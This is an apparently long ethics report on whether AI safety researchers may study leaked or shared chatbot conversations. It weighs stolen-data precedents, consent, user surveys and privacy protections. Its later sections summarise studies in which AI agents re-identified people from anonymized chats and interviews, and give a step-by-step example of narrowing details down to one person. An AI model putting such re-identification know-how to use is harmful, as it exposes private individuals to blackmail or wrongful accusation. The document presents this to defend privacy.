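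Thomas and colleagues give more weight to the argument that researchers need the data, provided that the research has enough public benefit and does no additional harm. Waldek and colleagues made this argument for studying hacked data from Iron March, a neo-fascist forum, and Gab, a social network that the far right uses. Violent extremists are few and dangerous to approach, and Iron March's members wrote as if nobody was watching them. By contrast, Poor and Davidson decided they wanted the Patreon data but didn't need it.

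Whether a researcher needs leaked chats depends on the research question. A leak may well be needed to find out how often a companion app responds dangerously to children, but not to find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a drug, because anyone can ask it. Even a real need for leaked data doesn't make a study worth doing. For example, a leak might be the only way to study what married people tell an AI girlfriend, but that alone doesn't justify the study.

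### The debate over Nazi medical experiments

The main objections to using stolen data come largely from the debate over Nazi doctors, who froze concentration camp prisoners, deprived them of oxygen and deliberately infected children. Some of the results entered the medical literature after the war, and doctors and ethicists still disagree about whether anyone should use them. *Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?* (Douglas, 2018) applies the arguments from such cases to internet data and concludes that internet researchers face the same problems as researchers in other fields who may obtain or use ill-gotten information.

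Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, set out both sides. Supporters of using the data argue that nobody can undo the deaths, and that ignoring a finding that could save a patient would add another loss. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan would allow its use to save lives if its users clearly condemn how the doctors got it. Others have claimed that using the data gives meaning to the victims' deaths. Farahani and Janhonen reject this because it measures people's worth by their usefulness as research subjects. The same objection applies to consoling victims of a chat leak by telling them they at least helped AI safety.

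Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia, at first used the Nazi data and argued for its use, but by 1987 he had begun to question this. In 1992 he concluded that scientists should not cite the data, though he still wanted them to have access to it.

Leaked chats are similar in some important ways. In both cases, someone else committed the original wrong, the people in the data never agreed to take part, and a later researcher can't undo what happened but might help others. Ienca and Vayena also make this comparison.

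The comparison with Nazi medical data fails in some respects, even leaving aside that stealing chats is nowhere near as bad as murder. The Nazi doctors hurt people to produce their data, so citing their results treats torture as a kind of science. Leaked chats are easier to defend using because people wrote them in the course of their own lives and the thief only copied them. But most of those people are alive, and a careless study could still expose them, which makes using the chats harder to defend in that respect.

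Findings from leaked chats are also often easier to check than those from the Nazi experiments. Critics have called the Nazi methods unscientific, and nobody can ethically repeat the experiments to check the results. But a researcher who finds a dangerous answer in a leaked chat can often send a similar prompt to the same chatbot. If the failure happens again, the researcher can publish the new test and leave out the user's conversation.

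### Complicity

People are complicit when they share responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. Researchers who use stolen data can reply that no one can help to cause a theft that has already happened. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, a paper on religious and moral objections to the vaccines, makes a similar reply about research with cells from aborted foetuses, arguing that a causal link to past wrongdoing does not make current research unethical. It also claims that using the results of past unethical research is a duty when the benefits are valuable enough.

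People who worry about complicity usually mean more than causing the crime. Catholic ethics, for example, distinguishes close cooperation with wrongdoing from remote cooperation. The Vatican accepted COVID-19 vaccines linked to cell lines from aborted fetuses because people who took them cooperated only passively and remotely in the abortions. Farahani and Janhonen apply the distinction to Nazi data. A patient who benefits from the data has not actively collaborated with the Nazis, but a researcher who knowingly selects it probably cooperates actively, because they could have chosen other work.

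By this reasoning, people who use a chatbot that a leak has made safer would be blameless, while the researcher who chose to use the stolen file would bear some blame. But it is hard to say what the researcher has done wrong if the thief gains nothing and the researcher condemns the theft in the published paper. Condemning a theft is easy, though, and a researcher can do it while building a career on the stolen data. Even so, complicity is a weak objection to someone who only downloads a file that is already public. It becomes much stronger if the researcher deals with the thief, for instance by requesting more data or promising credit.

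### Encouraging the next leak

Using stolen data might make another theft more likely, even if the researcher had no part in the first. Thomas and colleagues list this among the possible harms of using illicit data. It matters more for chats than for the Nazi experiments, because a journal citation won't lead anyone to repeat those experiments, but hackers regularly steal chatbot data.

How much a study of stolen data encourages hackers depends on what they want. A blackmailer doesn't care whether researchers publish a paper. But the anonymous hacker behind the Carna scan wanted people to use the results, and the hacker who broke into an "AI girlfriend" site went to the press. Someone who believes that AI companies hide dangers could see a respected safety study as proof that stealing the logs was right. Safety research might therefore encourage theft more than password research does.

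American courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly to discourage the police from breaking the rules. That works because the people who break the rules are the ones who want the evidence. Most hackers and researchers have nothing to do with each other, so refusing to use leaked data probably deters few thefts. Using the data could even help prevent leaks. If a study embarrassed a company for its chatbot's answers as well as its poor security, other companies might protect their logs better or delete them sooner. There seems to be no good evidence on the size of either effect.

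Farahani and Janhonen describe a rule-utilitarian version of this objection, which judges an action by what would happen if everyone followed the rule behind it. One paper on Muah.AI's prompts might change nothing, but if researchers generally accepted stolen data whenever it was useful, people could lose trust in science. This is a good reason to reject a general permission, though a rule could still include a narrow exception for serious dangers.

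### Wrongs that nobody discovers

In 1991 Stephen Post wrote that using the Nazi data without the victims' consent would "violate the violated anew". Waldek and colleagues apply his words to hacked data. On this view, a study can wrong people who never hear of it or suffer from it.

Many people would agree that a neighbour who reads your diary while watering your plants has wronged you, even if the neighbour tells nobody and you never notice any difference. A researcher who reads a stranger's chat about a failing marriage has a better motive but does something similar, because the stranger has no say in it either.

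Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on people's well-being, disagree about whether it is harmful to read someone's messages without their ever finding out. It harms nobody if well-being is happiness, but if well-being means having your life go as you prefer, the reading counts against the study, because most people prefer that strangers not read their private messages.

Researchers could try to avoid the wrong by asking for consent. Waldek and colleagues decided that asking would do more harm in their case. They would have had to identify the extremists first, and someone who had left the movement might have felt shame and fear, or even returned to it. They concluded that a consent waiver with strong privacy protection was easier to justify. They accept that most of the users would probably have refused, since the research aims to frustrate what extremists want, and they openly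 side with liberal democracy. That defence does not apply to chatbot users in general, because someone who asks for advice about a divorce, for example, has no violent plans for a study to frustrate.

The philosopher Carol Quinn, whose work Farahani and Janhonen discuss, argues that the wrong is the victims' loss of control. She holds that survivors of the Nazi experiments, or their families and representatives, must control the data from those experiments, because control can restore some of the dignity the victims lost. For leaked chats, this would mean giving the exposed users a say in any study and taking their requests to delete their chats very seriously.

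### The stolen job applications

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, by Tadayoshi Kohno, Yasemin Acar and Wulf Loh, presents an invented case in which requests for deletion conflict with a useful study. A research group has a copy of stolen job applications and could test the stolen hiring model for racial and gender bias, but many applicants want the group to delete its copy of the data.

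Kohno and colleagues add details that sharpen the conflict. The public suspects bias but has no proof. Analysts expect the company to handle a hundred times as many applicants in five years. The researchers would publish nothing that could identify an applicant, but they would have to keep the data after publication in case the company disputed their results. To simplify the comparison, Kohno and colleagues also assume that anyone a fairer system passes over will still find a job they want.

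A consequentialist, who judges an action by its results, would study the data. The theft has already harmed the applicants, and a fairer system could help far more people than the study would upset. Kohno and colleagues reach this answer whether they measure well-being by happiness, by people's preferences or by an objective good such as finding suitable work.

Their rights-based analysis uses the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as a means to an end. Applicants still have a right to privacy after the theft, and many have explicitly asked for deletion. Studying their applications to help other people would treat the applicants merely as a means, so the researchers must not do it. Asking for permission would not solve the problem, because the researchers would have to get the applicants' contact details from the stolen file.

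Kohno and colleagues say that both analyses are simpler than a real decision would be. The consequentialist analysis depends on benefits that will occur only if the company changes its system. The Kantian analysis treats duties as absolute, but many rights-based thinkers hold that a more pressing duty can override another. Future applicants also have a right to fair treatment.

The case also gives the researchers only two options, but a third would avoid much of the conflict. The thieves stole the model itself, so the researchers could test it for bias by writing applications for invented people who differ only in race or gender and seeing whom it selects. They would need the real applications only to count how many people the bias had already affected. Using the stolen model would still wrong the company and might be illegal, but it would respect the applicants' wishes. Researchers who want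 to study a chatbot can usually send it invented messages without using anything stolen.

### Changing the facts

Suppose first that no applicant had asked for deletion. The consequentialist answer would hardly change, since it already favoured the study. The Kantian case for refusing would lose its clearest support, but Kohno and colleagues hold that the right to privacy covers data intended to be private even after someone makes it public. The applicants' silence would also be weak evidence of agreement, because people cannot object to a leak they have never heard of. Most chatbot leaks probably resemble this version of the case.

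Now suppose the stolen files come from a chatbot company and include a memo showing that the company knows its product encourages suicidal users to harm themselves and has told nobody. For a consequentialist, using the files now has a larger and much more certain benefit, because publication could force the company to fix the product. The rights-based analysis also changes, because users have an interest in knowing that a product may endanger their lives, and a company has a weak claim to keep such a danger secret.

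This makes a strong case for using the memo, but a weaker one for reading the chats. Thomas and colleagues note that making a company or government more transparent may bring greater benefits than revealing information about individuals, because it checks power. They mention RFC 7624, an internet engineering document that drew on Edward Snowden's leaked files to plan defences against mass surveillance. RFC 7624 treated the US National Security Agency, from which the files came, as the attacker. A safety researcher could treat the chatbot company similarly, but the users in its logs are the people the research is supposed to protect. The researcher might need to read a few chats to confirm what the memo says, but would have little excuse for reading them all.

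If there is no memo, researchers may not know that the company is hiding anything until they have read the chats, and they cannot justify opening the file by what they later find in it. They need a reason beforehand, such as complaints from users or a failure that shows up in donated conversations.

Finally, suppose the researchers buy the job applications from the thief. The data and results are the same, but the researchers are now helping to fund crime. Thomas and colleagues class paying offenders as an illicit way to obtain data, which can lead to prosecution. A consequentialist has to count the people the thief or an imitator may rob next. Someone who starts from rights can object that the researchers have joined a trade in other people's secrets. Complicity and encouragement are both powerful objections here, and the study would need an extraordinary benefit to overcome them. Ordering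 a theft in advance would be worse still, because the researchers would share responsibility for all of it.

### Can benefits to future users outweigh the wrong?

A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so AI safety researchers can argue that preventing even a rare failure could help more people than a typical leak exposes. This argument is sound but incomplete, because the chance that a particular study will protect users matters more than the number of users.

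An invented example shows how much the benefit can shrink. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and one of its failures seriously harms 100 of them each year. A team wants to search leaked chats for the cause. The leak has a 10% chance of revealing something the team could not learn otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that the company will then act on it. If it does, the repair will prevent half of the harm.

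Expected number of people protected each year = 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

Protecting one person a year from serious harm is worth a lot, but the team might read the private conversations of tens of thousands of people for that chance. The 100 people harmed each year would be a misleading measure of what the study could achieve. The benefit depends heavily on whether anyone is ready to use the result. If a regulator had already promised to act on a confirmed finding, the 20% chance might rise to 80%, and the expected number of people protected each year to four.

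Some people in AI safety worry about disasters that could kill everyone, and the same arithmetic then makes even a tiny chance of preventing one look valuable. If a study had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If the chance were one in a billion, it would save eight. Nobody can tell which chance is closer to the truth for a study of leaked chats, or whether the study would help at all. An argument that accepts such guesses would also justify paying hackers, and even ordering the theft. Researchers who reject those conclusions need a stronger justification than a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

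Farahani and Janhonen propose a minimum benefit for the use of Nazi data, measured in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. Their minimum could allow research on a fatal disease but not on cosmetics. A board that includes representatives of the victims would also review each proposal. AI safety has no comparable unit, and any estimate of lives saved by a chat study would be very rough. But researchers can still distinguish grave purposes, such as finding out whether a chatbot helps suicidal people hurt themselves, from trivial ones, such as finding out which websites it cites most.

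Such a minimum would not satisfy a strict Kantian, who thinks that no number of beneficiaries entitles a researcher to use someone merely as a means. Many other people would accept using the data if the stakes were high enough. Farahani and Janhonen imagine Nazi data that contained a breakthrough in treating cancer, and ask which side would have to prove its case. For leaked chats, the burden of proof should fall on the researchers, because they stand to gain a publication, while the people in the chats bear the risk and usually can't speak for themselves.

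A plan to look through 300 million leaked messages for "safety issues" would not meet that burden, because nobody could say what it was likely to find or who would act on it. A plan to check one chatbot might. Suppose several families have reported that the chatbot gave their children instructions for suicide. The company denies it, the chatbot is still in use, outside tests have been inconclusive, and a regulator is waiting for evidence. The researchers could then say what they expect to find and who would be safer if they found it.

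## Did the people in these conversations agree to be studied?

Almost none of them agreed to be studied. They agreed to other things, such as a company's terms of service or the creation of a share link, but each of these permits much less than research. People who defend the use of leaked chats often cite these agreements.

### Terms, links, search engines and research

Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts the company's terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what those terms allow, using 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Google and OpenAI also let human reviewers read some chats, and Google kept the reviewed ones for three years. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to do research with data they had aggregated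 or de-identified.

The terms permit some research, but only by the company and whoever it works with. Muah.AI's users gave no permission to the hacker who took their prompts, or to anyone who later downloads them.

Making a share link lets whoever receives the address read the chat, but it doesn't mean the user agreed to let strangers find it. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) describes how the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 shared conversations with Muse, Meta's AI agent, by searching a commercial archive of the web addresses that people's browsers look up. Muse had put the title of each shared chat in its address. The chats included a loan application and an internal sales analysis. Meta then suspended the sharing feature, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*.

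Letting search engines list a chat comes closest to publishing it, but many ChatGPT users may have misunderstood the box they ticked to allow this. If they had meant to publish their chats, as people who write letters to a newspaper do, the objection about consent would be much weaker, because researchers don't ask permission to study such letters.

By contrast, participants in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) signed a consent form before using a chatbot for about two weeks. They knew that researchers would collect their messages and that OpenAI would also process them. They could remove any message they didn't want studied, or withdraw by email and have their data deleted.

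| Conversations | Accepted the company's terms | Made a share link | Let search engines list it | Agreed to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muah.AI (hacked) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Muse (links found in an archive) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grok (indexed links) | Yes | Yes | Nobody asked them | No |
| ChatGPT (indexed links) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ticking a box they may have misread | No |
| WildChat | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, to the use and publication of their data |

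Yan and colleagues' point that ShareChat's users shared their chats voluntarily is true of the links, but it doesn't extend to research.

### The Meta AI feed

In late April 2025 Meta released an app for its chatbot, Meta AI, with a public feed called "Discover" where people could read other users' conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reports that a security researcher found home addresses and information about court cases in the feed. According to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), some users seemed to think that the "Share" button saved a chat privately.

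Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public* reports that Meta replied that chats were private by default and that users could withdraw a post. Raicu's *Prompt Privacy* notes that Meta also argued that users had to take several steps to share anything. Users who took those steps may still not have understood what the buttons did.

SiliconANGLE took the sensitive details as a sign that users hadn't meant to publish them. That inference is convincing for a home address but less so for a divorce or an illness, which some people discuss in public on purpose. The feed probably mixed deliberate posts with accidental ones, and a researcher who downloaded it could not have reliably separated them.

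### What users know about their chats

Informed consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to, and most chatbot users know little about what happens to their data. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. Only 24% had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. About 29% knew they could stop a company from training on their chats, and 7% had done so. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American users, recruited largely through social media, and found that they also rarely read privacy policies.

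Malki and colleagues' survey suggests that users worry much more about a leak than about company staff reading their chats. It found that 9% were quite or very concerned about a company training its models on a user's chats, 25% about its staff reading them, and 63% about a scenario in which a cyberattack put chats, names and email addresses on the internet. These results weaken the argument, made by some people, that reading a leaked chat takes little from users whose chats company staff may already read. A study that removed the names might worry users less than the leak itself, but the survey didn't ask about that.

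### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain this difference. Under this theory, sharing information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting where the information was first disclosed. A patient who tells a doctor about an infection expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. Telling the employer would break the norms of medicine, even though the information is the same.

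*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to chat data. The theory describes each flow of information by five features: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions under which it is passed on. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her miscarriage and asks when she can go back to work. She is sending health information about herself to a company, which uses it to answer her under its terms. If a hacker steals the chat and a researcher studies it, the type of information and the person it is about stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the conditions change.

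The theory therefore gives a reason to reject the claim that anyone may use a chat once it is public, but it doesn't forbid every new use. Nissenbaum allows that breaking an established norm can be justified if the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. The woman wanted safe advice, and a study that exposed dangerous advice would serve that purpose, though she might still object to being used as the example.

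### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

Chatbots are so new that their privacy norms are hard to know. Tran and colleagues tried to measure them by showing 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways: who received the chats, where the recipient was based, the purpose, which conversations were involved, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the chats were anonymised, and whether personal details had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

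The average rating was 37.6. Leaving users uninformed lowered it by about 4 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Failing to remove personal details lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by 1.4. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Ratings were about the same for sharing with university researchers as with insurance companies, and for studying AI's risks to society as for personalising advertisements.

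These results allow a rough estimate of the rating for a careful study of leaked chats. The estimated rating was 41.4 when the recipient was a hospital, the purpose was to improve user experience and every safeguard was in place. Changing the recipient to a university computer scientist adds 1.0, changing the purpose to studying AI risks adds 0.4, and not telling the users subtracts 4.2, which gives about 38.6.

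41.4 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 4.2 = 38.6

The two additions are small enough to be due to chance. Either way, the average user would consider the study somewhat inappropriate. But individual ratings varied widely (standard deviation 31 points), so many were well above neutral.

The wording of the scenarios may have lowered the ratings. Participants read that someone had "asked for consent", but not that consent had been given. A participant could have imagined refusing and then learning that the company shared the chats anyway. This might also explain why participants rated just being told almost as highly as being asked. None of the scenarios mentioned a leak, which participants would probably have rated lower.

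It is also doubtful that users care so little about purpose. When Tran and colleagues asked directly, participants were fairly willing to let chatbots use their chat history to give them better answers (63 out of 100), but not to let anyone use it to make their social media posts more popular (27). Malki and colleagues' participants also distinguished sharply between uses. The scenarios changed only a phrase or two each time, and half of the participants finished the entire survey, including all 30 scenarios, in under 18 minutes, so some may have stopped noticing who the recipient was.

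There seem to be no surveys about researchers reading leaked chats. The closest evidence is about public posts. In a survey of Twitter users published in 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes found that few had known researchers could use their public tweets, and that most thought researchers should ask first. The users' answers also depended heavily on who was doing the research and what it was about. Users may therefore be more sympathetic to safety researchers than Tran and colleagues' figures suggest, but the researchers have no evidence that most users would agree to be studied.

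### Chats that users later delete

Participants in an ordinary study can usually withdraw, but a user whose shared chat is in an archive can only delete the original, and probably believes that this is enough. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 76% expected a deleted chat history to disappear permanently at once, and another 12% expected this within days. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) was more sceptical and wanted an independent body to confirm that companies had deleted chats as promised.

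No such body can recall every copy. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT, an early public collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details. Yet they cite a Hugging Face page for a ShareGPT dataset, which they accessed in May 2025.

Researchers can reasonably keep studying a deleted chat if the user meant to publish it, just as a library may keep a book whose author regrets it. But if the user meant to show it to one friend, deleting it is the nearest thing to withdrawing from a study, and researchers should stop studying it.

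When chats come from share links, researchers can often respect a user's decision to delete one. They can check whether each link still opens before starting the analysis and again before publishing, and drop any chat whose link is dead. Some links will be dead because the company removed them, but researchers usually can't tell which, so dropping them all is safer. This makes the sample more biased, but a researcher who can reproduce a failure from a deleted chat can still publish the reproduction.

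Researchers cannot tell from hacked files whether a user has since deleted their data. Someone may have deleted their Muah.AI account the day after the breach, but the stolen copy would not change.

### People who never used the chatbot

Chats often contain information about people other than the user. Users describe their partners, paste in emails from colleagues and ask what is wrong with their children. The Muse chats that Claroc found included a company's holiday schedule with the employees' names. Those employees hadn't accepted any terms or pressed any button, and may never have heard of Muse.

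A user's consent doesn't cover the other people mentioned in a chat. Someone who donates a chat in which they accuse a named colleague of assault can't consent on the colleague's behalf. The colleague has no chance to reply, and the accusation may be false. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users and asked those who had shared other people's information whether they had considered that others might do the same to them.

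Historians face the same problem with letters and diaries. It is less serious in a safety study than in most other research, because the study is about what the chatbot did. A team can usually describe how a chatbot responded to an accusation without recording anything about the accused. Using the same file to study how people's partners behave would be much harder to justify.

### Children and people in crisis

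Research with children normally requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. King and colleagues point out that children can't legally consent to companies training on their chats, yet four of the six companies they examined appeared to train on them. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. Anthropic barred users under 18 but didn't check their ages, so even a leak of Claude's logs could contain children's chats.

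Asking parents for permission can endanger a teenager who has told a chatbot that they are gay or that a parent hits them, because the request could reveal it. Leaving out every chat that seems to come from a child avoids this danger, but then the study can't show how the chatbot responds to children. Excluding these chats still requires a person or program to read enough of each chat to guess the writer's age.

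People in crisis can often make their own decisions, but they may have written things they never would have if they had expected strangers to read them. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) disclosed diagnoses and described trauma in detail, often while using a chatbot for something else. The paper calls their sense of privacy illusory, because courts can demand the chats and American law doesn't protect them the way it protects medical records.

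Pressing "Share" is also weaker evidence of a free choice when the user is delusional. A user who believes that ChatGPT has helped them discover a new theory of physics may share the chat because of that belief, and may be horrified after recovering that they did. The chats that most interest researchers of delusions may therefore be public because of the delusions themselves.

### When researchers may go ahead without consent

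Medical researchers sometimes study old hospital records without asking every patient. Some patients have died or moved, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, which can distort the results. If researchers had to ask each person, they might miss a drug's dangerous side effects. This is the main ethical argument for consent waivers, and it also applies to leaked chats, because the people a chatbot has harmed most may be the least able to answer a researcher's email.

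Asking people for consent can also hurt them. The researcher would first have to identify who wrote an anonymous chat, and the message may look like blackmail. Some people in the archived ChatGPT chats were planning to leave violent partners, and a partner who reads their email could learn of the plan from the request.

A warning could also save such a person by letting them change the plan. That is a reason for the company to warn its users, since it usually knows which account a chat came from, but it is not a reason for the researcher to ask their permission to study them.

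Critics of waivers reply that a wrong is still a wrong when avoiding it is impractical. A photographer who can't find the people in a private picture, for example, still doesn't have their permission to exhibit it. The critics are right that people whose chats are studied under a waiver haven't consented, and researchers shouldn't imply that they have. But if the lack of consent were enough to rule out a study, it would also rule out the hospital studies, which most people accept when the risk is low and the benefit is large.

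A hospital holds its records lawfully, whereas hacked chats are stolen. Patients can also expect a hospital to use their records to improve treatment, but people who write to an AI girlfriend don't expect a thief to pass their chats to a university. A waiver of consent for hacked chats therefore needs a more serious purpose and stronger protection than one for hospital records.

A waiver of consent is also easier to justify when researchers can't reach people who might well agree than when they expect most people to refuse, because it then overrides those people's wishes. Overriding them was easier to defend for the violent extremists whom Waldek and colleagues studied than it would be for ordinary chatbot users. Tran and colleagues' ratings suggest that many users would object, so researchers can't assume that they would have said yes. Laws add their own conditions, but a study can meet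 those and still be hard to justify to the people in it.

### Notice, opting out and user panels

Researchers who can't ask for consent can still give people some say. The simplest way is to announce the study before it begins and explain which data it will use and why. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025) called on Meta to notify everyone who had shared a chat publicly and explain how to delete it. More than 10,000 people signed the petition, and Meta briefly introduced a mandatory warning screen for users about to share a chat.

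Meta could notify its users because they had accounts. A notice on a university's website would reach almost nobody whose conversations are in a leaked file, and it could lead curious readers to the leak. Tran and colleagues found that people mind less when they are told, which supports notices that users actually receive but only weakly supports a website notice.

A notice can also let people opt out of the study. Someone who made a share link could send it to the researchers and ask them to drop the chat, without giving a name. If a hacked file contains email addresses, the team could convert them into codes, apply the same conversion to the address of anyone who objects, and delete the matching chats. But researchers shouldn't treat a lack of objections as agreement. Only 7% of Malki and colleagues' participants had opted out of training, and most didn't know they could.

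Researchers could also show their plan to a panel of people who use the same kind of chatbot, including some who have turned to it in a crisis. Unlike survey participants, the panel could read the actual plan, ask questions and suggest changes. Its members would probably disagree with one another. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports on interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Ten hid or disguised personal details, while five shared freely, in part because they hoped their struggles would help others.

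A panel can't consent for anyone else, and researchers who choose its members could easily fill it with supporters. An outside group, such as a charity for people harmed by chatbots, should therefore choose the members. The panel should also be able to reject the research plan, or at least have its objections printed in the paper.

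## Can researchers protect the people in the conversations?

Researchers can greatly reduce the risk that a study exposes someone, but deleting the names from a long private chat doesn't make it anonymous. The remaining details often fit only one person, and AI agents, which can search the web and work through a task in steps, can sometimes identify that person for a few dollars. The safest course is to hold as little text as possible, delete it early and publish none of it, but this also makes the results harder for others to check.

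### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million web searches made by about 650,000 of its users over three months. It wanted to help academics. CITP Blog's *Great, Now They'll Never Give Us Data* points out that they had been making do with a few old datasets. AOL replaced each user's name with a number but kept all of that user's searches together.

User 4417749 had searched for "numb fingers", landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one nearby subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. Schneier on Security's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) reprints her reaction when a reporter read part of the list to her: "Those are my searches." She often looked up her friends'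 illnesses, so a stranger would have been wrong to read her medical searches as a record of her own health. UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006) reported that the release had turned her life upside down. AOL deleted the file within days, but people had already copied it.

Two decades later, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL search histories to an AI agent with web access. They left out users who had searched for their own names and chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records. Because of how they chose the histories, this one-in-four rate can't be generalized to all AOL users.

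### How details add up

A chat can identify its author even without names. For example, a year of one woman's leaked conversations could still identify her after software has removed her name, email address and town.

In January a user complains that the bridge she crosses to work will be closed until summer. A web search for the closure points to a town of 30,000 people. In March she asks how to calm a frightened horse before an injection, and mentions she has been a vet for twenty years. The town might have 15 vets. In June she says her twins are about to start school, which fits perhaps two of them. In October she wants help with a speech for her choir's fiftieth anniversary, and the local newspaper has printed a photograph of the choir's chair, a vet, with her name underneath.

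30,000 residents → 15 vets → 2 with young twins → 1 who chairs the choir

In August she had asked how long she would need to stop drinking before a blood test. Anyone who has identified her from the horse, the twins and the choir now knows that she asked this. Software that removes personal information would have no obvious reason to delete those details. Deleting her side of the conversation wouldn't be enough either, because a chatbot often repeats what a user has told it ("Good luck with the twins!").

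### What AI agents can identify

The best evidence about conversations with an AI comes from Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that interviews people. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 scientists who had discussed published work and used an AI agent to search for it. The agent found the right publications for six of them, including theses with a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

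In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11, and the team judged nine of the names correct. They also tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. After the team removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly named 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most people.

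In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), an agent searched for the people in all 1,250 interviews. For 43 interviews, or 3.4%, it repeatedly named the same person. These matches are only probable because the published data doesn't include the interviewees' identities. To measure how often models name the right person, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of them. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training, without searching the web.

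The 3.4% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary professionals, and the 48% figure to people with a public profile. Neither applies directly to leaked chats. Most users of a companion app have no publications to search for, but their chats may run for months and cover their whole lives. In the test closest to a leak, Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The conversations came from their own group, which had at most 12 users, and the agent correctly named one member.

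These tests mostly imitate a stranger with a search engine, but a former husband who reads about the bridge and the twins doesn't need to search. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who already knows a little. They ran a commercial tool for removing personal information on patient descriptions from medical exam questions, then gave a program three reworded facts about each patient to find the matching description. By their measure, 74% of the original information could still be inferred.

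An attacker who has some of a person's chats can also look for the rest. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared the content of anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. They matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users, and for 50% to 75% of a small group of programmers who used coding agents. At the setting that produced these results, the method also wrongly matched 10% of the users who weren't among the known users.

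Wrong matches also do harm, because a blackmailer who relies on one will threaten somebody who never wrote the chat. When Wen and Li's agents had the right name in their search results but settled on another answer, they named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a model guess the age, gender and country of 1,057 people from donated ChatGPT histories, excluding the messages in which users stated these details. The model guessed countries well overall, but it mistook half of the women for men and often mistook Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons.

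### Collecting and storing the chats

Researchers should decide whether they need a leaked file before they download it. *Researchers Yearn to Use AOL Logs, but They Hesitate* (Hafner, 2006) reports that Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, downloaded the AOL logs immediately, then decided that they revealed too much about individuals and kept his copy "in cold storage". An unused copy can still leak, and a court can still demand it. But researchers can't be sure what a file contains until they open it. Sometimes they can avoid the download by asking a security company that already holds the data to run one search and report the number of matches.

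Researchers who do download leaked conversations should take only the fields they need. A study of dangerous medical advice needs the messages, the date and the name of the model, but not email addresses or payment records. Leaving out unneeded fields works well, but most of the danger is in the messages themselves, which the study needs. Even a table without text can expose people. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, withheld tables of numbers about public chats because message length, combined with scores from the software under study, could be used to trace the original conversation.

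Encryption protects the file if someone steals the computer. But researchers have to decrypt the text to work on it, and most ordinary accidents happen while it is decrypted. For example, someone makes a copy for a test, or a program saves a fragment in an error log.

### Removing personal details

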